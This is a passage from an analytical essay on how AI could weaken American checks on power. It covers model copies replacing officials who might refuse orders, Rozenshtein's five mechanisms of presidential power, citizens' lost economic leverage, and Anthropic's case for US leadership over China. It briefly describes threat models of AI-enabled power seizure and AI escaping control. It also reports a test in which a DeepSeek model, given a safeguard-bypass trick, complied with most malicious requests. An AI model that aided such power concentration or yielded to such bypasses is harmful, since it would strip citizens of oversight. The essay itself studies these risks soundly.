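| 50 copies of one model | 99% | 1% |

Replacing people with copies of a model can therefore remove the check or make it almost absolute. The last row shows the outcome hoped for from law-following AI, agents designed to refuse illegal instructions even from the government that runs them. That outcome depends on who trains the model and whether the government can switch to another. A president may be able to replace the model's supplier, just as presidents can replace an attorney general.

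These percentages are illustrative, and neither people nor copies behave so neatly. One resignation can encourage others, and a purge can frighten a whole department. An official could divide an illegal order among copies of a model so that each piece looks innocent, as officials have long been able to do with human staff. Using models from several competing developers would restore some independence, unless the developers had all trained them to obey in the same way.

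### Five ways AI could strengthen a president

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was once a lawyer in the Justice Department's national security division. He learned there that the federal bureaucracy is very hard to govern, and that this gives civil servants much of their independence. In an October 2025 lecture, he described five mechanisms by which AI could concentrate power in the presidency. Four expand what a president can do, and one gives the president closer control over the people who do it.

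He began with emergency powers. Presidents claim some of these directly from the Constitution, as Lincoln did when he blockaded Southern ports, and Congress has granted them others. More than 40 national emergencies were in force when Rozenshtein spoke. Courts usually defer to the president in an emergency, so the main limit has been that emergencies were rare and temporary. AI could remove that limit by giving foreign attackers a cheap way to threaten the country constantly. In his example, an attack on infrastructure ends within 48 hours, but the government keeps the surveillance it set up in response.

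Perfect enforcement would remove a different limit on the US government, which has too few prosecutors to apply its thousands of criminal statutes. Officials have to choose their cases, which leaves room for mercy. Rozenshtein imagines a system that finds every person who has overstayed a visa and automatically starts proceedings against each one. Because the Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", a president might claim a duty to use such a system. But Congress set many penalties assuming that prosecutors would overlook minor cases, so enforcing every rule would punish people more harshly than Congress intended. Rozenshtein concedes that automated enforcement might be more consistent and accurate than human enforcement. But a prosecutor who drops a petty case is also refusing in a small way, and this system would make such refusals unnecessary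 and perhaps impossible.

What he calls information dominance rests on a Supreme Court doctrine that the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech. Staff time used to limit how much officials could say. With AI, a White House facing a scandal could send each citizen a different defence of the president, press social media companies to make congressional hearings less visible, and publish enough to drown out its critics. This may be the weakest of the five mechanisms, because opposition parties and newspapers can use the same tools and the First Amendment does limit officials who coerce companies into suppressing speech. But even if neither side prevailed, attribution could suffer, because voters would struggle to agree on whom to blame without a shared account of what happened.

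In national security, Rozenshtein borrows the term "double black box" from the law professor Ashley Deeks. The inner box is an AI system whose decisions even its designers cannot fully explain, and the outer box is official secrecy. Members of Congress would struggle to understand such a system even if they were allowed to see it, and it might act before they knew there was anything to oversee. In his example, foreign software probes the eastern power grid at 3:47 a.m. Within three minutes an American system has disrupted the other country's military networks, and the president hears about it at breakfast. Rozenshtein presents this as a gain in presidential power, but the president in his example decides nothing, so Congress has lost control without the president gaining it. A mistake made this way may be harder to correct than a president's mistake, because no person made the decision and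 learned from it.

Rozenshtein considers central control the most dramatic of the five. Under the unitary executive theory, the president must control everyone who exercises federal executive power. The Supreme Court has moved towards this view, notably in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020). Yet the power to dismiss an agency's head does not enable one person to supervise nearly three million employees. Those employees may delay, misread their instructions, or not know what the president wants. Truman predicted that his successor Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen.

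AI could help with this in several ways, including by monitoring staff. Rozenshtein says that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used one of Meta's models to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. The same method could search all their messages for dissent. Rozenshtein was more cautious in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a later conversation with Goldsmith, where he said he did not know how far DOGE had got with a similar exercise.

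A more ambitious system would learn the president's preferences from speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would have to clear their decisions with it, and aides would show the president a sample of its answers so he could correct it. Rozenshtein thinks even a hard-working president can follow only 20 or 30 major issues. With this "cognitive proxy", a president could in effect have an opinion on every wetlands permit and organic label in the country.

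The law professor Jack Goldsmith doubted that the proxy would be accurate, and used the American strikes on boats near Venezuela as a test case. President Trump said that he would not have wanted the second strike on one boat in September 2025. Goldsmith asked whether an AI system would have predicted that better than the defence secretary and the commander. Rozenshtein answered that Trump's preferences are unstable and that a proxy would be least useful in such prominent cases. He argued that it would matter most in obscure offices that no political appointee is watching, and that it would not need to be perfect, only closer to the president's wishes than the staff it overruled.

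In the lecture Rozenshtein called artificial general intelligence "possibly decades away". Progress in 2026 has made that remark outdated. He expected AI to build large software projects and produce advanced mathematical proofs by 2030 at the latest, and it was doing both by the autumn of 2026. His argument doesn't depend on general intelligence, because it involves much easier tasks, such as sorting email, scoring asylum applications and comparing a memo with a list of priorities.

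The government has adopted AI more slowly than the technology has advanced. In May 2026, O'Keefe and colleagues, including Rozenshtein, wrote that the most advanced AI had yet to transform how the executive branch works, and they expected the branch to keep lagging behind private companies. Goldsmith was very sceptical that the government would be competent enough to build Rozenshtein's system within three to five years. Rozenshtein accepted much of this, but thought that officials could already automate self-contained decisions such as asylum claims, and that a president who was even 10 percent more powerful would be a serious matter. The slow pace gives Congress time to set rules, but it is weak evidence about what will happen once the systems are in place.

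### Officials whom nobody elected

Goldsmith also asked why closer presidential control of the bureaucracy should be bad. Voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy. Thomas Jefferson and Franklin Roosevelt both wanted more control over it, and people who vote for a change of policy have a fair complaint if officials quietly prevent it. Even rare refusals can block many lawful orders. If any one of 50 officials can stop an order, and each independently refuses 1 percent of the time, about 40 percent of lawful orders fail.

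The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Seila Law*, noting that only the president and vice president are elected by the entire nation. Rozenshtein thinks this is a poor argument for presidential control, but he says anyone who accepts it should be delighted by software that copies the president's preferences into millions of decisions. He is warning supporters of the unitary executive theory that it would have a result they probably do not want.

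Rozenshtein gave Goldsmith two replies to the democratic objection. He said that people who like the idea should imagine a president they detest having the same power, and that a balance between the president, Congress and the civil service may express the will of the people better than any one of them. Goldsmith was not satisfied, and asked why the result should be called a dictatorship if the president is elected and the AI obeys the law. Rozenshtein replied that the question relied heavily on the assumption that the AI would obey the law, when nobody was sure how to build such a system or whether Congress would insist on one.

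Much of this disagreement depends on what officials are refusing. An official who refuses an illegal order is upholding a statute that elected legislators passed, or a constitution that also binds the president, but that defence isn't available to one who delays a lawful order because he dislikes it. Officials often have to act before any court has ruled on whether the order is legal. Open refusal, with reasons that a judge can examine, therefore takes less control away from voters than quiet delay does. It also takes more courage, and an administration can punish it more easily.

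Some resistance helps the president as well. Goldsmith observed that discussion between agencies can bring out facts the president did not know. An AI system that faithfully applied the president's preferences might also apply his mistaken beliefs. Rozenshtein thought AI might learn to deliberate too, and a president could ask it for objections. But an official can raise an objection that nobody asked for. When Michigan's unemployment office stopped requiring a person to review each accusation of fraud, it removed people who might have objected.

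## The case that the checks depend on citizens' economic leverage

Most citizens will never be given a government order that they could refuse to carry out. A nurse in Ohio, for example, cannot stop the White House from freezing somebody's bank account, but politicians still have reasons to care what she wants. She can vote against them. She also pays income and payroll taxes, helps keep a hospital open, and might serve in a large war. These contributions give her economic leverage, which is the influence people have over a government because it needs their work, taxes or military service. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, argues that ordinary people's political power depends heavily on this leverage and that AI could take it away.

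If this argument is right, politicians could gradually lose their reasons to listen to the people their mistakes hurt. That danger would remain even if everyone in government followed the law and no official obeyed an illegal order.

### Taxes in exchange for a say

A ruler who wants money can try to seize it, but people hide their goods, move them abroad or produce less, and collectors are expensive. Asking for people's consent is often cheaper, and they can demand something in return. According to Ross (2001) in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, scholars of early modern England and France have argued that demands for representation grew out of rulers' attempts to raise taxes.

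Charles I of England tried to avoid this by dissolving Parliament in 1629 and ruling without it for eleven years, living on customs duties and on levies that Parliament had not approved. In 1640 he needed far more money for a war against the Scots, so he had to summon Parliament again, and its members arrived with a long list of grievances. American colonists later used the same principle against the British Parliament, which taxed them but gave them no seats.

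Taxation does not always lead to representation. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had made people demand that governments account for how they used the money. Heavy taxes there caused revolts but not pressure for democracy. American women paid taxes long before the Nineteenth Amendment secured their right to vote in 1920, and residents of Washington, D.C., still pay federal income tax without a voting member of Congress.

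The pessimists' history is less comforting than it sounds, because the need for human labour has supported slavery as well as parliaments. Southern planters depended on enslaved people's work more than most governments have depended on their citizens' work, and they used force to get it. People gain leverage when they can withhold what a government needs, or at least make it hard to extract.

### Soldiers and votes

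Some historians make a similar argument about armies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws on Charles Tilly, who thought that states became more inclusive partly because they relied on their people for taxes and soldiers. *The Intelligence Curse* gives an ancient example. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers had bronze weapons, and they dominated both the battlefield and society. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many infantry, and power then spread more widely and economic inequality fell.

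American history offers some support for this view. In 1918 President Wilson asked the Senate to approve votes for women as a war measure. The Twenty-sixth Amendment lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while the government was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. But southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting until the 1960s, even though Black Americans had fought in both world wars. Military service gave people a good argument for the vote, but people in power still had to accept it.

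The timing is also a problem for the theory. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, suggests that robot soldiers could free governments from needing popular support. One commenter objected that longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, but democracy had not followed. Another argued that Athens had depended on well-trained heavy infantry, not a mass of interchangeable peasants.

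Americans have already lost much of the leverage that military service gave them. The United States ended the draft in 1973 and now fights with a volunteer force of well under 1 percent of the population, yet the young men it stopped conscripting kept the vote. This is fairly strong evidence that voting rights can outlast the military need that helped to create them. But human volunteers might still refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and replacing them with robots would remove that protection too.

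One commenter on the essay doubted that robots could secure even a mine against a hostile population, unless their owner was willing to kill or expel the people living there. People might therefore still be able to threaten sabotage after human armies are gone. That threat would give them some protection against open plunder, but it is a poor way to get a benefits office to correct its records.

### A state that needs fewer people

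Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep governments responsive. People influence the state deliberately, by voting and campaigning, and unintentionally, because it cannot function without them. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that relies on most people paying their taxes voluntarily has a reason not to enrage them. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than elections, although nobody has seen a modern state without it.

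In this account, AI weakens citizens' influence gradually. Companies replace workers with AI, so a growing share of tax revenue comes from AI profits. Agencies automate because software is cheaper, faster and easier to control than staff. Politicians still win elections but increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. At each stage, the government loses less by ignoring its citizens. This can happen without anyone planning it and without AI systems rebelling. Rivalry between countries adds pressure to automate, since a government that keeps people in its defence and administration may fall behind one that does not. A race to stay ahead of China could therefore speed up American citizens' loss of leverage.

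Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil that don't depend on its citizens' work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine make this comparison their central argument. Most governments profit from educating people, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. An oil state can pay its bills without that tax. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, which eventually runs out and still needs people to manage it. In response to the common objection that parents will always want human teachers, they argue that somebody has to pay for the school, and that a government that gets no return from educated workers will lose its reason to do so.

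Some rentier states treat their people better than others. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers face, since a credible threat of revolt can lead them to build a welfare state. Omanis gained hospitals but not the power to dismiss the sultan. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would remain credible against AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones.

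Both works tend to treat a state as an investor looking for a return, which describes American politicians badly. A senator earns nothing when schools increase tax revenue. She wants to be re-elected, and the vote of someone who pays no tax counts as much as anyone else's. The argument works in a democracy only if citizens' loss of economic leverage also makes it easier for leaders to stop votes from counting. Kulveit and colleagues claim that it does, because a government that gets little from its people loses less by restricting their liberties. This is the most important step in their argument, and most of the evidence for it comes from oil-rich countries.

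### What oil did to democracy

Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He gave each a democracy score from 0 to 10 and measured its reliance on oil by dividing its fuel exports by its GDP. He tested whether this reliance predicted the score five years later, after allowing for the country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

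Ross estimated that reliance on oil at the level of Nigeria or Kuwait lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Crop exports had no such effect. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of its earnings reach them before the state can take a share. The damage was greatest in poor countries. In his model, an oilfield producing $10 billion a year lowers the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per person starts at $800, but by only 0.16 points if it starts at $8,000. He saw no discernible harm in Norway, Britain or the United States.

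Comparisons between countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia had a king before it had oil, so its lack of democracy does not prove that oil kept it from democratizing. Economists often address this problem with fixed effects, which essentially compare each country with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used this method.

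In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo mainly compared each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource wealth grew. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they judged that only eight might have suffered a resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about the years before the 1970s but wrong about the period since about 1980. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, so more than half of the long record contains almost no information about oil's effect on democracy. Foreign companies then kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments seized those profits, largely by nationalising the industry. After 1980, countries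 with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. They also objected that many oil states had become more democratic only because most of the world had, and that states without oil had moved further towards democracy.

If oil money protects autocrats, losing it should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examined 36 countries where production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about nine points on a 100-point scale, relative to the general trend among these producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests for democracy and competitive elections became more common. Other events could explain these changes only if they coincided with the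 peaks in many countries at different times.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil wealth harms democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative association that varied considerably between regions and institutions. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus that a general curse exists but substantial evidence that oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. This gives the pessimists less support than they need, because evidence that oil helps dictators survive doesn't show that a new source of revenue would ruin an established democracy.

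### Norway had its democracy first

When Norway discovered oil in the late 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since its independence in 1905. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who says the country also already had a capable bureaucracy, little corruption, a good legal system and a press that scrutinized these institutions. Oil now provides about 30 percent of the state's revenue, and the national fund that invests the proceeds holds more than $300,000 per citizen, yet Norwegians can still vote their government out.

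Norway does not seem to be the only democracy to have withstood oil wealth. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) compared 12 countries with synthetic controls, which are weighted mixtures of other countries chosen to match each one before its oil discoveries peaked. After the peak, India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic, showed no significant change. All the others except Gabon ended up less democratic than their controls. Guyana is a more recent case. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that oil has not transformed its politics as the theory predicts. They attribute the threats to its democracy to ethnic polarisation, winner-take-all elections and politicians' weak commitment to democratic norms.

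The United States resembles Norway more than Nigeria, so the oil studies give Americans some reason for confidence. But oil has replaced only some of Norwegians' taxes and very little of their work. Norway still gets about 70 percent of its revenue from other sources, and it needs its citizens to teach, nurse, police and fight. There is no example yet of a democracy whose government can do without both its citizens' taxes and their work.

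### What would happen to federal revenue

The US government is far from a rentier state. In the 2025 fiscal year it collected about $5.2 trillion. About 51% came from individual income taxes and 33% from payroll taxes, which fund Social Security and Medicare. Corporate income tax brought in about 9%, and customs duties and all other sources about 7%.

Suppose AI takes over some of the work people do, and the wages they would have earned become profits for companies that make or use AI. Suppose also, as a rough assumption, that 70 percent of individual income tax falls on wages. Taxes on wages then supply about $69 of every $100 in federal revenue, and the government collects about 28 cents in tax for each dollar of wages. If it taxes the new profits at the full corporate rate of 21 percent, it recovers three quarters of the lost wage taxes.

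| Share of wages that becomes AI profit | Total revenue, if today's is $100 | Share from individual income and payroll taxes | Share from corporate tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | 84% | 9% |
| 30% | $95 | 67% | 26% |
| 60% | $90 | 48% | 45% |
| 90% | $84 | 26% | 66% |

*The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching for governments to become more dependent on corporate taxes. In the average OECD country, these taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. If total US wages fell by 30 percent, the US government would depend on corporate taxes almost as much as Norway's depends on oil. If they fell by 90 percent, its dependence would be close to Saudi Arabia's.

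The table leaves out economic growth, which could make the total much larger, and the income tax that shareholders would pay on dividends and capital gains. That tax would still come from individuals, but mostly from wealthy ones. Companies also use deductions to pay less than the full rate. If they paid only 10 percent on the new profits, losing 30 percent of wages would reduce revenue to about $87. The government might then be badly short of money long before it was independent of its citizens.

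The government could respond by taxing the remaining wages more heavily, up to a limit. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of the economy: (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)). Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε reflects how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 1, the limit is 37.5 percent when capital receives 40 percent of income, and about 17 percent when it receives 80 percent. Federal taxes on wages now amount to about 12 percent of the economy. On these assumptions, the government could keep raising that share from workers until capital received more than 85 percent of all income.

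Very little of this has happened so far. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of American income as stable at around 60 percent for over a century. An official measure covering only non-farm businesses had fallen to about 54 percent by the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, but much of that decline came in the 2000s, before AI could have caused it. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found a clearer sign of AI's influence in payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, while experienced workers had kept their jobs. This decline matters a great deal to young programmers but barely affects federal tax revenue. AI has improved greatly since then, so these figures are weaker evidence of how long Americans will keep their leverage than of how much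 they had in 2025.

### Rights that do not depend on work

The simplest reply to the pessimists is that people don't need a job to vote. The Twenty-fourth Amendment also forbids requiring people to pay a tax to vote in federal elections. Repealing it would take two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, and politicians would have to propose the repeal while the people they meant to exclude could still vote.

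However, officials can ignore an amendment without repealing it. The Fifteenth Amendment had banned racial discrimination in voting since 1870, but Louisiana cut its number of registered Black voters from more than 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. It used literacy and property tests, a poll tax and an exemption for men whose fathers or grandfathers had voted before Black men could. In 1903 the Supreme Court refused to order Alabama to register Black citizens whom the state had kept off the rolls in a similar way.

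This history weakens both positions. Voting rights did not survive when the people in power were determined to end them and the courts would not intervene. Southern landowners badly needed Black workers throughout this period, but that economic importance did not protect the workers' votes either. Congress eventually used its authority over the states to restore their rights through the Voting Rights Act of 1965. If the federal government itself took away voting rights, Americans would have no higher government to appeal to.

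Retired people are a more encouraging example. Most of them earn no wages, yet about three quarters of citizens aged 65 or over voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those under 25. Politicians are afraid of losing their votes. In 2005 President Bush had just been re-elected and his party controlled Congress, but his proposal to move part of Social Security into private accounts never came to a vote.

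Retired people's influence shows that people can get a great deal from a democracy after they stop working. But that influence depends on elections, because the law gives them little else to rely on. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court held that workers have no accrued property right to Social Security, so Congress can change the benefits. Retired people also have allies in younger workers, who pay for the system and expect to use it. Retired people could stop Congress from cutting their pensions as long as it feared voters, but if leaders made elections meaningless, they could not respond by going on strike.

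### Whether taxing or owning AI would restore leverage

A government could also replace lost taxes by taxing AI directly. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process and that companies already use for billing. AI companies would owe a percentage of what they charge for final consumers' use, but nothing on sales to businesses that use AI to make something else. Cloud companies, which run the models, would check the developers' token counts. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the system from inside.

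Taxing AI profits could pay for pensions, schools and an income for people without jobs, but it would not give those people leverage, because they would receive the money without controlling its source. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if citizens live mainly on state support, the state gains economic leverage over them. The history of oil makes this warning more serious. Andersen and Ross argue that oil became a strong obstacle to democracy only when governments captured the profits that foreign companies had been keeping. Heavy taxes on AI could give the US government the kind of income that nationalisation gave oil states. Leaving the profits with the companies is also risky, because American AI companies can lobby and fund campaigns in the country whose government their taxes would support.

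Citizens would be in a stronger position if they owned part of the AI industry. Shares in each person's name could pay dividends without an annual decision by Congress, and the government would then have to tax those dividends to get its revenue, as it now taxes wages. Owners could not withhold an AI system's work the way employees can withhold their own, but taking property from 200 million people would be conspicuous, and a court could stop it. This protection would fail if the government stopped obeying courts, because it could then order the companies to pay the dividends to the Treasury.

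Alaska has tried a weaker version. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a state fund built on oil revenue, and it has no personal income tax. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker, facing a large deficit, vetoed about half the money for the dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the veto because the constitution protects the fund's principal but not the payments. In 2018 voters elected a governor who promised to pay the full amount, but legislators have usually approved less. Oil money does not seem to have ended Alaska's democracy, since voters could still punish politicians for cutting the dividend, but residents could not make the state pay because they owned no shares in the fund.

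Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass token taxes while they still have an incentive to. Citizens' ownership of AI is even more urgent, because the government would have to give up control of the money as well as collect it. Americans who want shares in AI will have the most bargaining power while their income and payroll taxes still provide most of the federal government's revenue.

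## The view that American leadership is safer than Chinese leadership even with weaker checks

A person can believe that AI will weaken American checks and still want the United States to lead. Chinese citizens cannot vote the Communist Party out, China's judges answer to the party, and its censors decide what newspapers may print. If one of these two countries is going to lead, the case for American leadership only requires that American checks work better than China's, which they could do even after losing much of their strength.

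Anthropic sets out this position in *2028*. The paper describes two scenarios for that year. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, Chinese laboratories trail by only a few months, China has put AI to better use in its economy and armed forces than America has, and many poorer countries depend on cheap Chinese systems. Anthropic prefers the first because the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and to monitor people in Xinjiang by combining facial recognition, biometric records and intercepted messages.

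The paper also compares how cautious the two countries' developers are. By 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. In an American government test that used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures measure developers' caution more than a country's ability to correct mistakes, although outsiders can check a published evaluation.

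Anthropic has a commercial stake in the policies it recommends, including stopping Chinese companies from training on its models' outputs, a practice called distillation. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026), executives from Anthropic and OpenAI privately warned Washington about distillation. More than 100 companies signed a letter in July 2026 against restricting models that anyone can download, but Anthropic did not. The newsletter ChinAI, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, accuses the company of refusing to consider contrary evidence. A commercial motive doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to look for what Anthropic's paper leaves out. The paper describes at length how China's government could turn AI against its own people but doesn't discuss how a democratic government might do the same.

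### How China has corrected its mistakes

China's worst modern policy failure began in 1958, when Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward forced peasants into communes. Local officials were afraid to disappoint him and greatly exaggerated their harvests, and the state took its share of the grain based on their reports. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote privately to Mao about his worries, and Mao removed him from office. Tens of millions of people starved before the party changed course in the early 1960s. Mao later purged some of the leaders who had repaired the damage.

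The party has become much more competent since then, but it still punishes people for bringing bad news. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new disease. They withdrew the reprimand in March, after he had died of COVID.

China can also change course quickly. In November 2022 ten people died in an apartment fire in Ürümqi, and many Chinese blamed the lockdown for trapping the victims. Protests against the "zero-COVID" policy spread to many cities, and within two weeks the government had dropped most of its restrictions. The virus was already escaping control and the lockdowns were damaging the economy, so the protests were probably one cause among several.

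The Chinese protesters in this episode had no election to wait for and no independent court to petition. They relied on disobedience, and on a government that needed them back at work. If AI took away that need, they would lose most of their influence. Americans would lose some of what supports their elections and courts, but these would still exist, at least for a while. The gap between the two systems might therefore widen before it narrowed.

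### Whether the argument about enforcers applies to democracies

Anthropic argues that needing human enforcers for surveillance and repression has limited authoritarian governments, and that powerful AI may remove this need. Officials who refuse orders restrain an American president in the same way, and Anthropic's paper gives no reason why that restraint would survive if software replaced the officials.

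In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already accepted that the danger extends to democracies. Among the actors he most feared would use AI to seize power or repress people, he ranked democracies with advanced AI second, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of his own industry. He wrote that democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens, but that AI tools "require so few people to operate" that a government might get around those safeguards. He added that the safeguards were already eroding in some democracies. He compared armed democracies to an immune system, which people need to fight disease but which can also attack them.

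Amodei doubted that existing law would be enough. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but he thought it would probably let the government record every conversation held in public. Nobody could have listened to so many recordings before, but AI could transcribe them all and work out which citizens were loyal. His general rule was that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate, but was less sure where to draw the line on autonomous weapons, which democracies may need for their defence. With these weapons, he mainly feared that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

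Amodei still thinks the United States should lead. He considers China the country that most combines skill in AI with autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state, which gives it the clearest path to AI-enabled tyranny. But his policy differs from the one in the company's paper, because he calls for limits on the American government as well as on China's supply of chips. *2028* lists "resilience", a country's ability to keep its politics stable and its policies sound, as one of four fronts in the competition, but Anthropic chose not to discuss it there. Someone who read only the paper could conclude that America's part of the problem is solved once America is ahead.

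### Whether the gap would last

Critics think the difference between the two systems could disappear when it matters most. In *Why should I assume CCP AGI is worse than USG AGI?*, a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that any group controlling a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in its own country. In the United States, that would include Congress and the courts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the same point and casts doubt on whether the winning state could keep its own politics stable.

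If neither government needed anyone's cooperation, people's lives would depend largely on the character of whoever was in charge. *Beating China to ASI* (2025) considers this case, assuming the AI obeys at least one person. It argues that potential leaders differ more within each country than between the two, and expresses only a minor preference for an American victory.

A lead can also outlast the democracy that built it. Germany was a democracy and a world leader in physics at the start of the 1930s. When chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, Hitler had been in power for almost six years. An American government that abandoned elections would keep its data centres, and the further ahead it was, the less any other country could do about it. The danger is greater if Amodei is right that only comparably powerful AI can defend people against a government's AI, and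 that each generation of AI may help its owner extend the lead.

The best reply is that a Chinese leader who wanted to automate repression would start with far more control than an American president. The Chinese leader already has a national police system under party control, and no opposition could win an election and stop him. An American president would have to bring federal agencies, fifty states and some 18,000 police forces under control, with reporters watching and another election never more than two years away. That would take time, and each step would give somebody a chance to object. Statutes such as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army to enforce domestic law, would also constrain the president until somebody repealed or openly broke them.

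Democratic habits may also persist, although the people who make this argument on LessWrong are not very confident in it. One commenter said the American government of the last 50 years had been able to change and accommodate the public's beliefs, but added that this was probably a flawed description of how it works now. Another thought that earlier administrations might have kept behaving democratically even with overwhelming power, mostly out of inertia, but that the current one was much more willing to push against limits. Whether they are right depends on how well American checks have held since 2025.

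The reply about starting points is convincing if AI transforms government over ten years, but much less so if it happens in one. It shows that the United States would probably be the safer leader during the transition, but offers little evidence about how much of that advantage would remain afterwards.

### Early warnings

Secrecy is a stronger reason to prefer the United States, because its effects begin long before anyone has superintelligence. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a reply to Anthropic's paper posted in June 2026, is sympathetic to the idea of a Chinese lead but concedes this point. An American engineer who saw a dangerous model could tell a newspaper, while a Chinese engineer would probably be punished for doing so and would have to report it to the party instead. Reporting to the party can fail, as it did in 1959 when Peng Dehuai privately criticized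 the Great Leap Forward to Mao and the famine continued.

The same essay also argues the opposite case, that the party might move quickly against an AI escaping human control because it fears any rival for power. According to the essay, Chinese authorities have publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI, and have turned down advanced American chips to build up domestic production. Both choices slow Chinese AI, which suggests that beating America is not the party's only priority. But fear of a rival gives the party no reason to admit its own errors. It also doesn't help if junior officials hide the first signs of trouble to protect themselves.

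In *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone wrote that China might be a better steward of global safety than the United States. A participant asked whether a person in China could post the reverse on a Chinese forum without fear. They almost certainly could not, and people who cannot compare governments in public will find it harder to notice when their own is wrong. Free debate would help less, though, if AI gave leaders less reason to respond to it.

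### What racing does to the checks

Trying to secure an American lead could damage the checks that make the lead worth having. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American politicians have already sacrificed regulation to the race with China, and quotes a House Republican who told a hearing, "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence." Both parties share this attitude. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked at the same hearing for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

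Anthropic's remedy is a bigger American lead. In Amodei's version, export controls would hold China back for a few years, and democracies could "spend" that time on building AI more carefully. This is a reasonable plan if they do use the time that way. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (2025), OscarD prefers an American lead partly because it would make slowing down possible, but isn't sure that Americans would slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It notes that the Trump administration has announced a goal of "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

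Pulling ahead has its own dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that if the United States were about to gain an overwhelming military advantage, China might use force to prevent it. Racing may also fail to widen the American lead. The June 2026 reply to Anthropic argues that Chinese developers keep up partly by distilling American models, so faster American progress speeds them up too. Anthropic proposes stopping distillation, which would slow China without requiring American developers to move faster.

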